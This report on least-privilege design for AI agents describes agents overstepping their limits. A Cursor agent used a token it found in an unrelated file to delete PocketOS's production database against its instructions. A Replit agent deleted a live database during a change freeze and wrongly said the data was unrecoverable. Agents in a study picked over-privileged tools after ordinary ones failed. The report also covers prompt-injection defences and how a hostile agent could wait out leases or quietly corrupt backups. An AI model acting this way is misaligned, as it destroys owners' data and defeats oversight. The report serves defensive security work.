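Agents often use powerful tools they don't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 544 scenarios, and 6 of them chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time. If an owner gave an agent broad access for a month, recorded what it used and removed the rest, the agent could therefore keep access it doesn't need.

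Each scenario has six tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three have ordinary privileges, and the others have broader access or bypass a safeguard. In one scenario, the agent must change an employee's manager in a company's records. It can go through the personnel system, which checks and logs the change, or write directly to the employee database. Two language models and then human reviewers confirmed that the ordinary tools were enough.

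The researchers made the first call to each ordinary tool fail with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance. They counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. The rate of such choices ranged from 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

The agents were much less careful after tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but chose one in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had. An owner who logged its work during a week of unreliable services would have seen what looked like a need for administrator access.

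Newer models may still have this problem. *FORTIS* (2026) ran a related test on ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes the over-privilege in a test of this kind as substantial.

Telling an agent how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 scenarios on eight models, adding a note to each tool's description with its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. The notes reduced over-privileged choices on every model that made them at a measurable rate, by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. Notes in the same format about response times did not reduce them. This is the first evidence for the visible prices in elastic leases, although the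 test did not enforce a budget.

On most models, however, agents given the notes mainly waited to use the powerful tool until every ordinary one had failed once, even though retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. Combining the notes with an instruction to follow least privilege was more effective. In the best case, agents finished 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. In the remaining scenarios, almost half the total, they either didn't finish or used a powerful tool they didn't need.

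A more reliable way to measure need is to take a permission away and see whether the agent can still do the work. *Aletheia* (2026) describes this method for coding agents. The agent first does a task with every permission requested in its instructions. It then starts again from the same files with one permission missing, and the same functional tests check both results. If the agent is blocked, finds another way and passes the tests, it didn't need the permission.

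Removing permissions one at a time to find which ones an agent needs works only if someone can repeat the task and test whether it succeeded. It can also mislead. In Yang and colleagues' scenarios, the agent could lose any one of its six tools without harm, but not all six.

### Predicting permissions from the request

An agent that gets a different request every hour needs its permissions predicted instead. Enforcing a list of permissions is fairly easy once somebody has written it. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), for example, researchers supplied the permitted actions and resources for each task, so their tests didn't involve inferring them. Noyan's experiment tests the harder step of working out the list from the user's request.

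A language model wrote 600 office tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task's label listed the minimum permissions it needed, chosen from a set of 15 that included reading a database and emailing outsiders. An independent expert's labels agreed with these almost perfectly. Noyan trained a classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100.

Each permission had a risk weight of 3, 2 or 1, and an agent with all 15 permissions held 31 units of access. Departmental limits removed an average of 8.65 units per task (27.9%), and adding the classifier raised the reduction to 26.15 units (84.4%).

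The classifier alone removed 84.2%. Adding the departmental limits raised this by 0.2 percentage points, but only because they mistakenly took away permissions that two tasks needed and the classifier had correctly granted. The score rose because it also rewards removing permissions that a task needs.

Noyan's figures also imply that a system that gave each task exactly what it needed would score no more than about 86%. The classifier left an average of 4.89 units per task, of which 0.53 were unnecessary, so the average task needed at least 4.36 of the 31 units. A score of 84.4% therefore looks almost perfect on this measure, even though 23 tasks had under-grants.

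#### Why no setting was good enough

Besides the 10% limit on under-grants, Noyan's standard for deployment required an average precision of at least 0.90 across the 15 permissions. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed. None of the settings met both conditions.

| Classifier and setting | Tasks with an under-grant | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Noyan's trained classifier, strictest | 27% | 0.941 |
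| Noyan's trained classifier, recommended | 21% | 0.915 |
| Noyan's trained classifier, most permissive | 16% | 0.832 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, strictest | 22% | 0.895 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, most permissive | 10% | 0.697 |

Changing the setting mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) reports a similar result from a second study, AuthBench, in which frontier models both left out permissions that tasks needed and granted sensitive ones that went unused.

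Noyan blames the list of permissions more than the classifier. "Read the database" covers both a harmless product table and customers' personal details, and no classifier can grant one without the other. That permission accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants. Moving the decision about external email to a fixed list of approved cases raised precision to 0.940 and cut under-grants to 18%, but the result was still well short of the standard.

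Finer permissions would probably help most with over-grants. The missing permissions were spread almost evenly across 12 of the 15, so Noyan found no simple rule that would fix them.

Noyan also tried banning risky pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests, except where company policy allowed them. The bans made no difference when combined with the classifier, which had never granted a forbidden pair. Without the classifier, they reduced three departments' access by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions. The agent held both only because its department did, so a check before work began couldn't detect that it would use just one. Checking the pair when the agent tried to use it would have avoided nearly all of these failures, although Noyan did not test this.

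The results may be better than a real company would get, because the training and test tasks came from the same six departments and every request was legitimate. Someone who could alter the task description could cause the classifier to grant too much access.

### Needs that appear during the work

Sometimes the request doesn't contain enough information for any classifier to predict what the agent will need. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent needs only to find that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, so the agent now needs to read other emails and post the summary, which nobody could have predicted from the original request.

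#### Setting a policy when the task begins

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google prototype that sets an agent's limits at the start of each task. A language model reads the request and information the developer trusts, such as file names and the user's email contacts, then writes rules for the task. An agent asked to answer urgent work emails might be allowed to send messages only to company addresses and not to delete anything. An ordinary program enforces the rules, so a hidden instruction can't override them.

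In a test of 20 tasks, each run five times, the agent finished an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It finished 12.2 under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, but that policy also let the agent obey a planted message telling it to forward emails about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked this except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Under a fixed policy that blocked all changes, the agent finished no tasks because every task required a change.

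Conseca therefore improved security over the permissive policy while finishing almost as much work, though the test was small and used only one planted email. It also can't handle Alice's email well. The model that writes the rules isn't given the contents of emails, because an attacker might have written those emails, so the rules can't be based on what Alice has asked for.

#### Changing the policy after each step

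Progent allows an agent's permissions to change as it works. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, then proposes updates as tool results arrive. A separate program compares the new rules with the old ones. Updates that only remove permissions take effect automatically, but a person or an automated system must approve any that add permissions. For example, if a tool result gives the user's Slack name as "alice", the system can automatically restrict the agent's messages to that name. But if a hidden instruction leads the model to propose letting the agent send the inbox to an outsider, the change needs approval.

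Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests for prompt injection, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as good at their ordinary work. In these tests, the researchers approved every added permission automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the changes, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded.

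They also compared updating the rules during the task with keeping the first set throughout. The fixed rules stopped many attacks, because many requests make clear which permissions are needed. Allowing updates improved both security and the amount of work finished, even when the updates were approved automatically. Only 6% of updates added permissions, but at that rate a long task with 50 updates would still need about three approvals.

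Outside defences have less room to improve newer models' results on these tests. The main AgentDojo results used GPT-4o. Only 6.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 without Progent, and 0.5% with it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) found that two 2026 models resisted every attack in 20 banking trials each without any outside defence. Attacks adapted to a defence usually succeed more often than those in a fixed benchmark, although three adaptive attacks on Progent raised its failure rate only slightly.

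*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting which tools an agent can see at each step. Limiting whole tools can be crude, because an agent that needs to email Alice has to keep its email tool even though it doesn't need to be able to email everyone. When Shi and colleagues tested a simple filter that removed tools before the task began, it stopped fewer attacks and blocked more ordinary work than Progent.

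#### Authorising a calculation in advance

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes this further with a system called PAuth. OAuth is the usual way for a website to give a program access to an account. It can let an agent make transfers but can't limit it to the transfer the user requested. With PAuth, each service works out from the user's request exactly which call to expect.

An agent's needs can be known before it starts work, even when the exact amount of a payment isn't. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Chase doesn't know the balance, but it can work out that the payment should go to Citi and equal a quarter of the balance. Citi then supplies the balance, along with a digital signature that the agent can't forge. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 and rejects one of $101.

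PAuth authorised all 100 legitimate tasks in its test and blocked all 634 calls the researchers had altered, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. But Sharma and colleagues assume that the request is unambiguous and that every service has a language model able to translate it correctly into code. "Fix the failing build" doesn't determine which lines the agent should change, so it is hard to see what calculation GitHub could check.

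### How much work the limits prevent

The scores for PAuth, Conseca and Progent don't show which system is best, because PAuth's result measures whether services accept the right calls, while the other two systems' tests also measure whether agents finish their tasks. *Lingering Authority* (2026) compares fixed and changing permissions more directly, using PORTICO, a system for coding agents.

Its test includes many tasks that need a resource just outside the obvious scope. With narrow starting permissions and no way to extend them, agents finished only 21% of tasks. When PORTICO could grant specific extra permissions and later withdraw them, they finished 161 of 185 (87%). With a fixed list that included the extra resources from the start, they finished 180 (97%). Changing permissions during the work recovered most of the lost tasks, but about a tenth of all tasks failed that would have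 succeeded with broader standing access.

Other ways of stopping attacks can leave agents unable to finish far more of their ordinary tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two general policies that restrict where information can flow. Both reduced the rate of successful AgentDojo attacks to below 1%, about the same as Progent. But agents finished only 62.5% of ordinary tasks under one policy and 33.2% under the other, compared with 83.7% under the benchmark's own defence. An owner who looked only at attack rates would miss this difference.

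The loss in task completion also depends on the type of work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reran Progent with handwritten rules and recorded no successful attacks. While under attack, the agents finished 88.5% of office tasks but only 59.7% of banking tasks.

### Agents with one repetitive job

Permissions fixed at deployment can be right for a narrow agent. If every run needs the same few operations, the owner can identify them and remove permission for the rest. The owner can test whether a permission is needed by repeating a run without it, because the task is standard and the owner knows what a good result looks like.

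Some developers make an agent's needs predictable by giving it fewer choices. In interviews for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 8 of 35 participants described limiting which tools their agents could use or how. One had turned an agent into a "predefined workflow". Its permissions should then be about as easy to determine as those of a GitHub script, though someone still has to determine them, which the owners of those 447,000 workflows mostly failed to do.

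An agent's operations may be easier to predict than the resources it will need. In *aiAuthZ*'s banking test, a strict list of permitted actions reduced the success rate on ordinary tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The owner could have predicted that the agent would make payments, but not whom it would need to pay. An agent with a narrow job can therefore keep a fixed set of operations and still need a way to add a payee.

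An agent's configuration can be stable for months, but its owner has to test the permissions again after changing the tools, the task or the model. Anthropic's incident agent, for example, found a new use for Slack after a model upgrade.

### Agents with varied work

Parkinson and colleagues are right about general-purpose agents. Any fixed set of permissions that supports all of such an agent's work will be too broad for most individual tasks, and better administration can't change that. Noyan's departmental limits suggest that the excess is large.

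Setting permissions when each task begins is much better, but not reliable enough to be final. In Noyan's test, roughly one task in five lacked a permission it needed, even though the tasks were short and the company was invented. Better models and finer permissions may prevent some of those errors. Errors on requests like the one about Alice's email will remain, because the information needed to set the right permissions isn't available when the task begins.

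A sensible design would start with the predicted permissions, narrow them as the task becomes clearer, and allow additions up to a fixed ceiling. Progent's results support this approach over keeping the first prediction for the whole task. The ceiling still matters because it doesn't depend on text an attacker might have written. Within that ceiling, the agent's safety depends on how well the system distinguishes additions the user's task requires from those an attacker has requested.

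## Does shorter access prevent harm when an agent acts in seconds?

An issuer will sometimes grant an attacker's request that looks legitimate, and a short lease limits how long that access lasts. But an agent can do a lot before even a short lease expires, and how much the lease helps depends on what has gone wrong. Someone may have stolen the agent's credential or hijacked the agent with a hidden instruction. The agent may instead have made a mistake, or be pursuing aims that its owner does not share.

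### How much exposure a lease removes

A thief can use a stolen 90-day token up to 2,160 times as long as a one-hour token. The agent's workload makes little difference. Even if the agent renews its token every hour, a copy stolen at noon expires by one o'clock, and the thief loses access unless they can get the next token.

When the agent itself causes the harm, the benefit of shorter access depends on how much of the day the agent needs that access. Suppose an agent runs all day but needs write access to a database for only 20 minutes. With standing privilege it could damage the database at any time, and with leases it could do so during only 1.4% of the day. If it needs write access for 22 hours, it will have that access 92% of the time even if every lease ends promptly, so leases protect against its own misuse little better than standing privilege does. Such agents may become common,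 since IETF's *Authorization use cases* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, expects agents' tasks to run for hours, days or indefinitely.

Even the 1.4% figure overstates the benefit of leases if the agent runs for only those 20 minutes. An agent that is switched off makes no mistakes and reads no hidden instructions, so removing its access overnight prevents neither. Leases reduce an agent's own misuse only by removing permissions it would otherwise hold while working on something else.

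### The Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, let customers connect it to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. According to the news site SecurityWeek, attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, and later into Drift's cloud environment, where they took the tokens for customers' connections. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the attack, dates the thefts of customer data from 8 August to at least 18 August. SC Media reports that more than 700 organisations were affected.

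One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, published a timeline accurate to the second (Cloudflare, 2025). The attackers first logged in to its Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August. Over the next few days they counted records, studied how the support system worked and looked up its request limits. On 17 August they copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 202 seconds, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done.

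A one-hour token would have lasted almost 18 times as long as that export. The attackers took nearly five days because they chose to prepare carefully. A well-prepared attacker, or an AI agent doing the same research, might have finished within an hour. A short-lived token would have made this attack harder, but could have stopped it only if the attackers had not worked faster.

It might not have achieved even that, because of how OAuth usually handles expiry. An application often receives an access token, which opens the service and expires fairly soon, and a longer-lasting refresh token, which is used to get new access tokens. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) reports that the attackers stole refresh tokens. Anyone who can use a refresh token can keep renewing their access until somebody revokes it. While the attackers were still inside Drift's systems, they could also have collected new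 tokens as they arrived, however short-lived each one was.

A narrower scope would have helped much more. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact the company, which does not seem to require a credential that can export the text of its support cases. If the credential could only have added new cases, the attackers could not have used it to read old ones, even if they had kept it for a year.

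At the security company Zscaler, the chatbot's token was no longer needed. A Zscaler executive told CyberScoop that the company had deliberately put off retiring it until the end of August to make sure nothing was still using it. A lease that ended with the chatbot's last task would have prevented this theft, because the token would already have expired.

Expiry would also have limited what the attackers could do with the data. Larsen and colleagues think the attackers mainly wanted more credentials, such as cloud access keys and passwords that customers had pasted into support messages. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it had seen no suspicious use of them. If the tokens had lasted only an hour, nearly all of them would have expired long before the theft. Replacing a token makes the stolen copy useless, but nobody can undo the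 copying of a customer's contact details.

### Why revocation comes late

An owner who discovers a theft does not have to wait for the token to expire. The issuer can revoke it, but this also takes time. A stolen token remains usable for

T = min(L, n + p)

where L is the time left until it expires, n is the time until somebody notices the theft and orders the revocation, and p is the time until every service stops accepting the token.

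The attackers had about a week to use Cloudflare's token. They first used it on 12 August, and Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all Drift tokens on 20 August, three days after the export, but did not notify Cloudflare until 23 August. If the token had been valid for 90 days, revocation would therefore have cut the attackers' access from 2,160 hours to roughly 180. A one-hour token that could not be renewed would still have cut that to an hour. The best argument for expiry is that it works even when the owner has not yet discovered the theft.

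The last delay, p, depends on how services check tokens. Some check with the issuer on every request, so a revocation takes effect almost at once. Others check only the issuer's digital signature and the token's expiry time. This is faster and works even when the issuer is down, but these services will accept a revoked token until it expires. Services can also cache the issuer's answer for a few minutes, which means fewer checks with the issuer but can delay a revocation by that long.

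The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* describes the general problem as a gap between checking authority and using it. An agent may be entitled to act when it receives its token but no longer entitled when it acts. The paper argues that a person who loses authority halfway through a task stops, whereas an agent with nowhere to refer the problem may carry on. An agent could take hundreds of actions during a delay of even one minute.

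### Tokens that only one holder can use

Most of these tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who has a copy because the service checks the token but not who is presenting it. A thief can therefore use a stolen bearer token until it expires or the service detects that the issuer has revoked it.

The identity company Okta also used Drift, and attackers tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account. The attempt failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* calls this restriction the most important control in preventing a breach. From late October 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from another Salesforce add-on, Gainsight, in the same way. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that the company, also a Gainsight customer, again escaped harm. Okta sells identity products, but address restrictions are an old and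 widely available feature.

Cloudflare reported that the attackers connected from servers at Amazon and DigitalOcean, so accepting connections only from Drift's own IP addresses would probably also have stopped them, though not anyone who sent requests from inside Drift's systems.

Cryptography can tie a token to its holder more precisely. The agent holds a private key, ideally in hardware that can use the key but never reveal it. The issuer records the matching public key with the token. The agent signs each request with its private key, and the service checks the signature against the public key. A thief who copies only the token cannot produce the signature, so the token is useless on the thief's own computer.

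*OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer and Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard way to make an OAuth token work only for its intended holder. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* combines this restriction with short leases, so that each credential belongs to one task and expires when the task ends.

Binding a token to a signing key protects against token theft much better than expiry does, but it doesn't protect against someone who controls the agent. An attacker who hijacks the agent, or breaks into the computer it runs on, doesn't need to steal the key, because the agent can sign the attacker's requests and the service will accept every signature as valid. Credential proxies have the same limit.

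### Impossible or only tedious?

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) introduces a security guide of the same name. "Zero trust" means checking every request, wherever it comes from, and designing systems as if an attacker has already got in. jc-aiwiki's notes on the guide, *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, record its test for any security control, which is whether the control makes an attack impossible or just tedious. Rate limits and text-message codes mostly make attacks tedious. The guide warns that they become less effective against AI attackers, which can keep trying indefinitely at almost no cost per attempt.

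Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), published a month before the guide, lists expiring tokens among the controls that remain effective, along with hardware-bound credentials and the absence of a network route.

In *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test*, Hardt (2026) approves of the test but argues that short-lived bearer tokens fail it. A shorter life reduces the time in which a stolen token is useful, but somebody can still steal the token and use it. Hardt concludes that this is "tedious, not impossible" by the guide's standard, and that only a private key that never leaves the agent makes the theft impossible. Hardt has a stake in this as the author of *AAuth Protocol* (2026), which would replace bearer tokens with signed requests.

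Anthropic and Hardt seem to describe different attacks. A stolen one-hour token is useless the next morning if the thief cannot renew it, but in its first ten minutes it works on the first attempt. Agents make Hardt's point more important, because an automated thief can test a token and copy a database in less time than most leases last.

Hardt's own remedy, signing each request with a key, also prevents only the use of a credential without that key. If someone had hijacked the Drift chatbot and made it export the support cases itself, the signatures would not have stopped the export.

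Short-lived tokens are only the minimum for the guide's lowest tier of security, according to Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), and permanent keys count as a known gap even if the owner replaces them regularly. The middle tier adds mutual TLS, in which the caller proves that it holds a private key before the service accepts the connection, and the top tier keeps keys in hardware. Hardt complains that the guide treats keys that nobody can copy as an extra for organisations with the greatest need. The complaint seems fair for the lowest tier but less so for the middle one, where a copied token alone might not let an outsider connect.

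Pomerium, which sells an access gateway, also reports that the lowest tier allows narrow permanent roles and that just-in-time access appears only in the top tier. An agent in the lowest tier could therefore keep a permission indefinitely even if its token expired every hour. Hourly expiry would protect fairly well against old stolen tokens but hardly at all against the agent's own mistakes.

*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, from the newsletter diffuser, questions whether AI attackers have unlimited patience, because running a model costs money. This is a reasonable defence of rate limits, which might force an attacker to pay for a million attempts, but it does not help against an attacker who holds a bearer token and needs only one attempt.

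### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a credential did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

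The agent had no token for that, so it searched for one and found it in an unrelated file. Somebody at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deletion of data. The agent sent a single command, which deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. Its instructions forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

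Customers arrived to collect cars the next morning, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild reservations from payment histories and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered all the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

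The task did not require this access. A lease that expired when the work on the domains finished could have prevented the deletion, because the token the agent found in the file would no longer have worked. But if the lease had still been current, the access would have been just as dangerous. An hour is 400 times as long as the deletion took, and nobody could plausibly issue leases short enough to interrupt it.

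Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had complete control. Abdelwahab says Railway offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the steps for creating one did not make it obvious which kind to pick and that the easiest route gave too much access. A staging-only token would have protected the production database. However, the token was meant for managing domains, and if those belonged to the live service, the token would have needed access to production. PocketOS would then have needed a token that was also limited by operation, so that it could change domains but not delete storage.

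agenticmesh, in *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents*, proposes limits of this kind, such as permission to change files in two named folders. Hardt wants payment permissions to include the amount, the payee and a deadline. An agent that misunderstands its task may still stay within such limits, but it has far fewer ways to turn the misunderstanding into a disaster.

#### Making deletion reversible

Railway already had a safeguard that would have made the mistake much less serious. When someone deleted a volume through its website, Railway waited 48 hours before destroying the data, and the owner could cancel during that time. The API the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added one, and it now also delays the deletion of backups.

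Crane contacted Railway's staff within ten minutes of the deletion, so a 48-hour window would have been long enough. It would also have worked regardless of which token the agent used or why it deleted the volume. Under Anthropic's test, the delay makes immediate permanent loss impossible, although the agent can still delete the volume.

This protection works only if the agent cannot shorten the delay. PocketOS's backups did not protect its data because the command that deleted the data also removed access to the backups. Even if the deletion could have been undone, the rental companies would still have had some disruption while the database was missing.

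#### An instruction to change nothing

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported a similar incident with a coding agent from Replit. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the live database of the app it was building, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent said the data was unrecoverable, but Lemkin restored it with a rollback.

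Unlike the PocketOS agent, this one needed to change the app's database for much of its work, but not during the freeze. If the freeze had ended the agent's write lease, the system would have refused the deletion. Instead, Lemkin had to rely on the agent to follow an instruction. Separate test and live databases would also have helped, and Replit announced that change after the incident.

#### When expired access leads to a search for more

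Short leases could even contribute to a mistake like the one at PocketOS, which began when a credential failed and the agent looked for another. An agent whose lease runs out halfway through a task faces a similar obstacle. Yang and colleagues' tests showed that some models choose powerful tools more often after ordinary ones fail, so the PocketOS agent's response may not have been unusual.

One incident cannot show how often agents would search for other credentials when a lease expires, and this one involved a mismatch, which is not quite the same as an expiry. The risk is still a good reason to remove old tokens before shortening leases, and to give the agent an approved way to ask for more time. Otherwise, an owner might replace a limited permanent permission with a short lease, and the agent might use an administrator's forgotten key when the lease expires.

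### Hidden instructions

Shortening an agent's access from a day to ten minutes does little to stop a hidden instruction that takes ten seconds to carry out. The instruction takes effect only when the agent reads it, and by then the agent is working and probably has the access it needs for its task. A stolen token is different because a thief can use it while the agent is idle.

The scope of an agent's access matters more than its duration. Parkinson and colleagues conclude, for example, that a read-only token for one repository would have prevented the GitHub attack. A lease helps only if the agent's permission to write expires before the agent reads the stranger's text.

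Whether undoing an agent's actions helps depends on what the attacker wants. An owner can restore a deleted branch of code, but can't make private code secret again once the agent has published it and people have read it. A delay before publication would be more useful than being able to delete the code afterwards, because the owner could stop its publication before anyone read it.

### An agent with aims of its own

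Leases reduce the harm from events that happen at random times, but an agent that deliberately works against its owner can behave well until it gets a lease with the access it wants. If it receives write access for 20 minutes a day, it can wait for those 20 minutes, which would be enough time for 133 deletions as fast as the one at PocketOS.

It could also try to defeat a delay meant to protect against mistakes. A 48-hour window works because somebody notices the database is missing. An agent that wanted to destroy data permanently might instead corrupt a few records a day until the good backups had expired. The Drift attackers similarly deleted their export job, and Cloudflare had to reconstruct the theft from the remaining logs. Keeping logs and backups outside the agent's reach would make such concealment much harder.

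A narrow scope is the most dependable protection, because it works whatever the agent intends and however long it waits. But it limits only the access that somebody has granted. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that a malicious dataset had exploited two ways of running code on its systems. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison attributes the attack to OpenAI and calls it an accident.

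This accident shows a route that an agent with hostile aims could take, because no task at Hugging Face called for this access and an intruder who exploits a software flaw does not have to ask an issuer for a lease. The accident is not good evidence that the AI system itself had such aims. Willison notes that models able to turn flaws into working attacks are much more dangerous than models that can only find flaws. After such a break-in, the intruder can use any credentials it finds on the machine, so their scope and remaining life still limit how far the damage spreads.

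## Who approves each request, and what power does the approver hold?

An owner who grants an agent standing privilege decides once what it may do. If the agent has no standing privilege, each request for more access requires a new decision, which in a large company could mean thousands of decisions a day. A person, a program that applies fixed rules, or another language model can make these decisions.

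Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which constantly ask for permission, usually to run a command rather than to receive a credential. In both cases, the approver has to tell legitimate requests from harmful ones.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before running most commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, but did not say how many prompts were counted or over what period. Anthropic gave the figure while explaining why it had built auto mode, which replaces most of the prompts with an automatic check. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the approval rate at 97%.

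Parkinson and colleagues cite the 93% approval rate when they warn that users are likely to approve broad increases in access just to get on with their work. The rate alone can't show this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Fatigue also can't explain why OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves 99.1% of the requests it receives.

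Testing whether reviewers are paying attention requires giving them a request they ought to refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were in an ordinary coding study. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That difference is much better evidence of approval fatigue than the 93% figure.

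Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that auto mode would have allowed, and 110 got past both.

The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than developers protecting their own code, so 13.6% may be too pessimistic. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But real developers would have to be several times more careful than the testers to match auto mode on commands like these.

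Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some of the rejected plans were probably safe but not what the user wanted. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports a similar pattern among experienced users, who approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often. People may supervise agents better when they have fewer, larger decisions to make.

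### How too many prompts bring standing privilege back

Users who get tired of prompts also find ways to stop them. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any script in a language such as Python, and a Python script can do nearly anything its user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks turned off. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI reports finding similar Python rules among its own staff.

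A rule like that is standing privilege that the user granted to get rid of a prompt. An organisation that abolishes standing access and then asks a person to approve every request could easily end up with broad permanent permissions again, this time with no record of who decided on them.

### Fixed rules and model-based approvers

Both companies now use fixed rules for routine actions and a model for the rest. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit them within its project without further checks. A language model classifier judges most other actions. Its quick first pass flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second pass clears most of those, leaving 0.4% blocked. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), terminal sessions on every plan now start in auto mode.

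OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it needs no approval. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have prompted a user for approval, but a separate reviewing agent handled them instead and approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer method four times and stopped to ask its user three times.

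Fixed rules are the better choice when somebody can write the policy down. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 1,215 access requests, giving them the written policy for each. Ordinary policy engines supplied the correct answers, so by definition they made no mistakes. The best model wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. Another approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests, and the third refused 174 of the 767 permitted ones. Adding the third model as a second reviewer after the best one removed the single wrong approval but blocked 171 more requests that the policy allowed.

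But no written policy can settle whether "clean up my branches" includes branches on a shared server. Auto mode's classifier also tends to go wrong on what the user has agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

Both kinds of approver also have trouble when the text of a command doesn't reveal what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. It deletes only those files in one project, but deletes the source code in another where somebody has changed the project's settings.

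#### One approver, five tests

Auto mode's error rates depend heavily on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling an old job when colleagues have jobs with similar names. Wu and colleagues hid the harm inside tools that the user had asked the agent to run, and paired each dangerous task with a matching harmless one. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether auto mode would allow calls that a task didn't need, and gave more weight to the more harmful calls.

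| Test of auto mode | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real use by staff | 17% of 52 dangerous actions | 0.4% of 10,000 calls |
| Anthropic, planted commands | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 81.0% of 142 unsafe actions | 19.8% of 111 safe actions |
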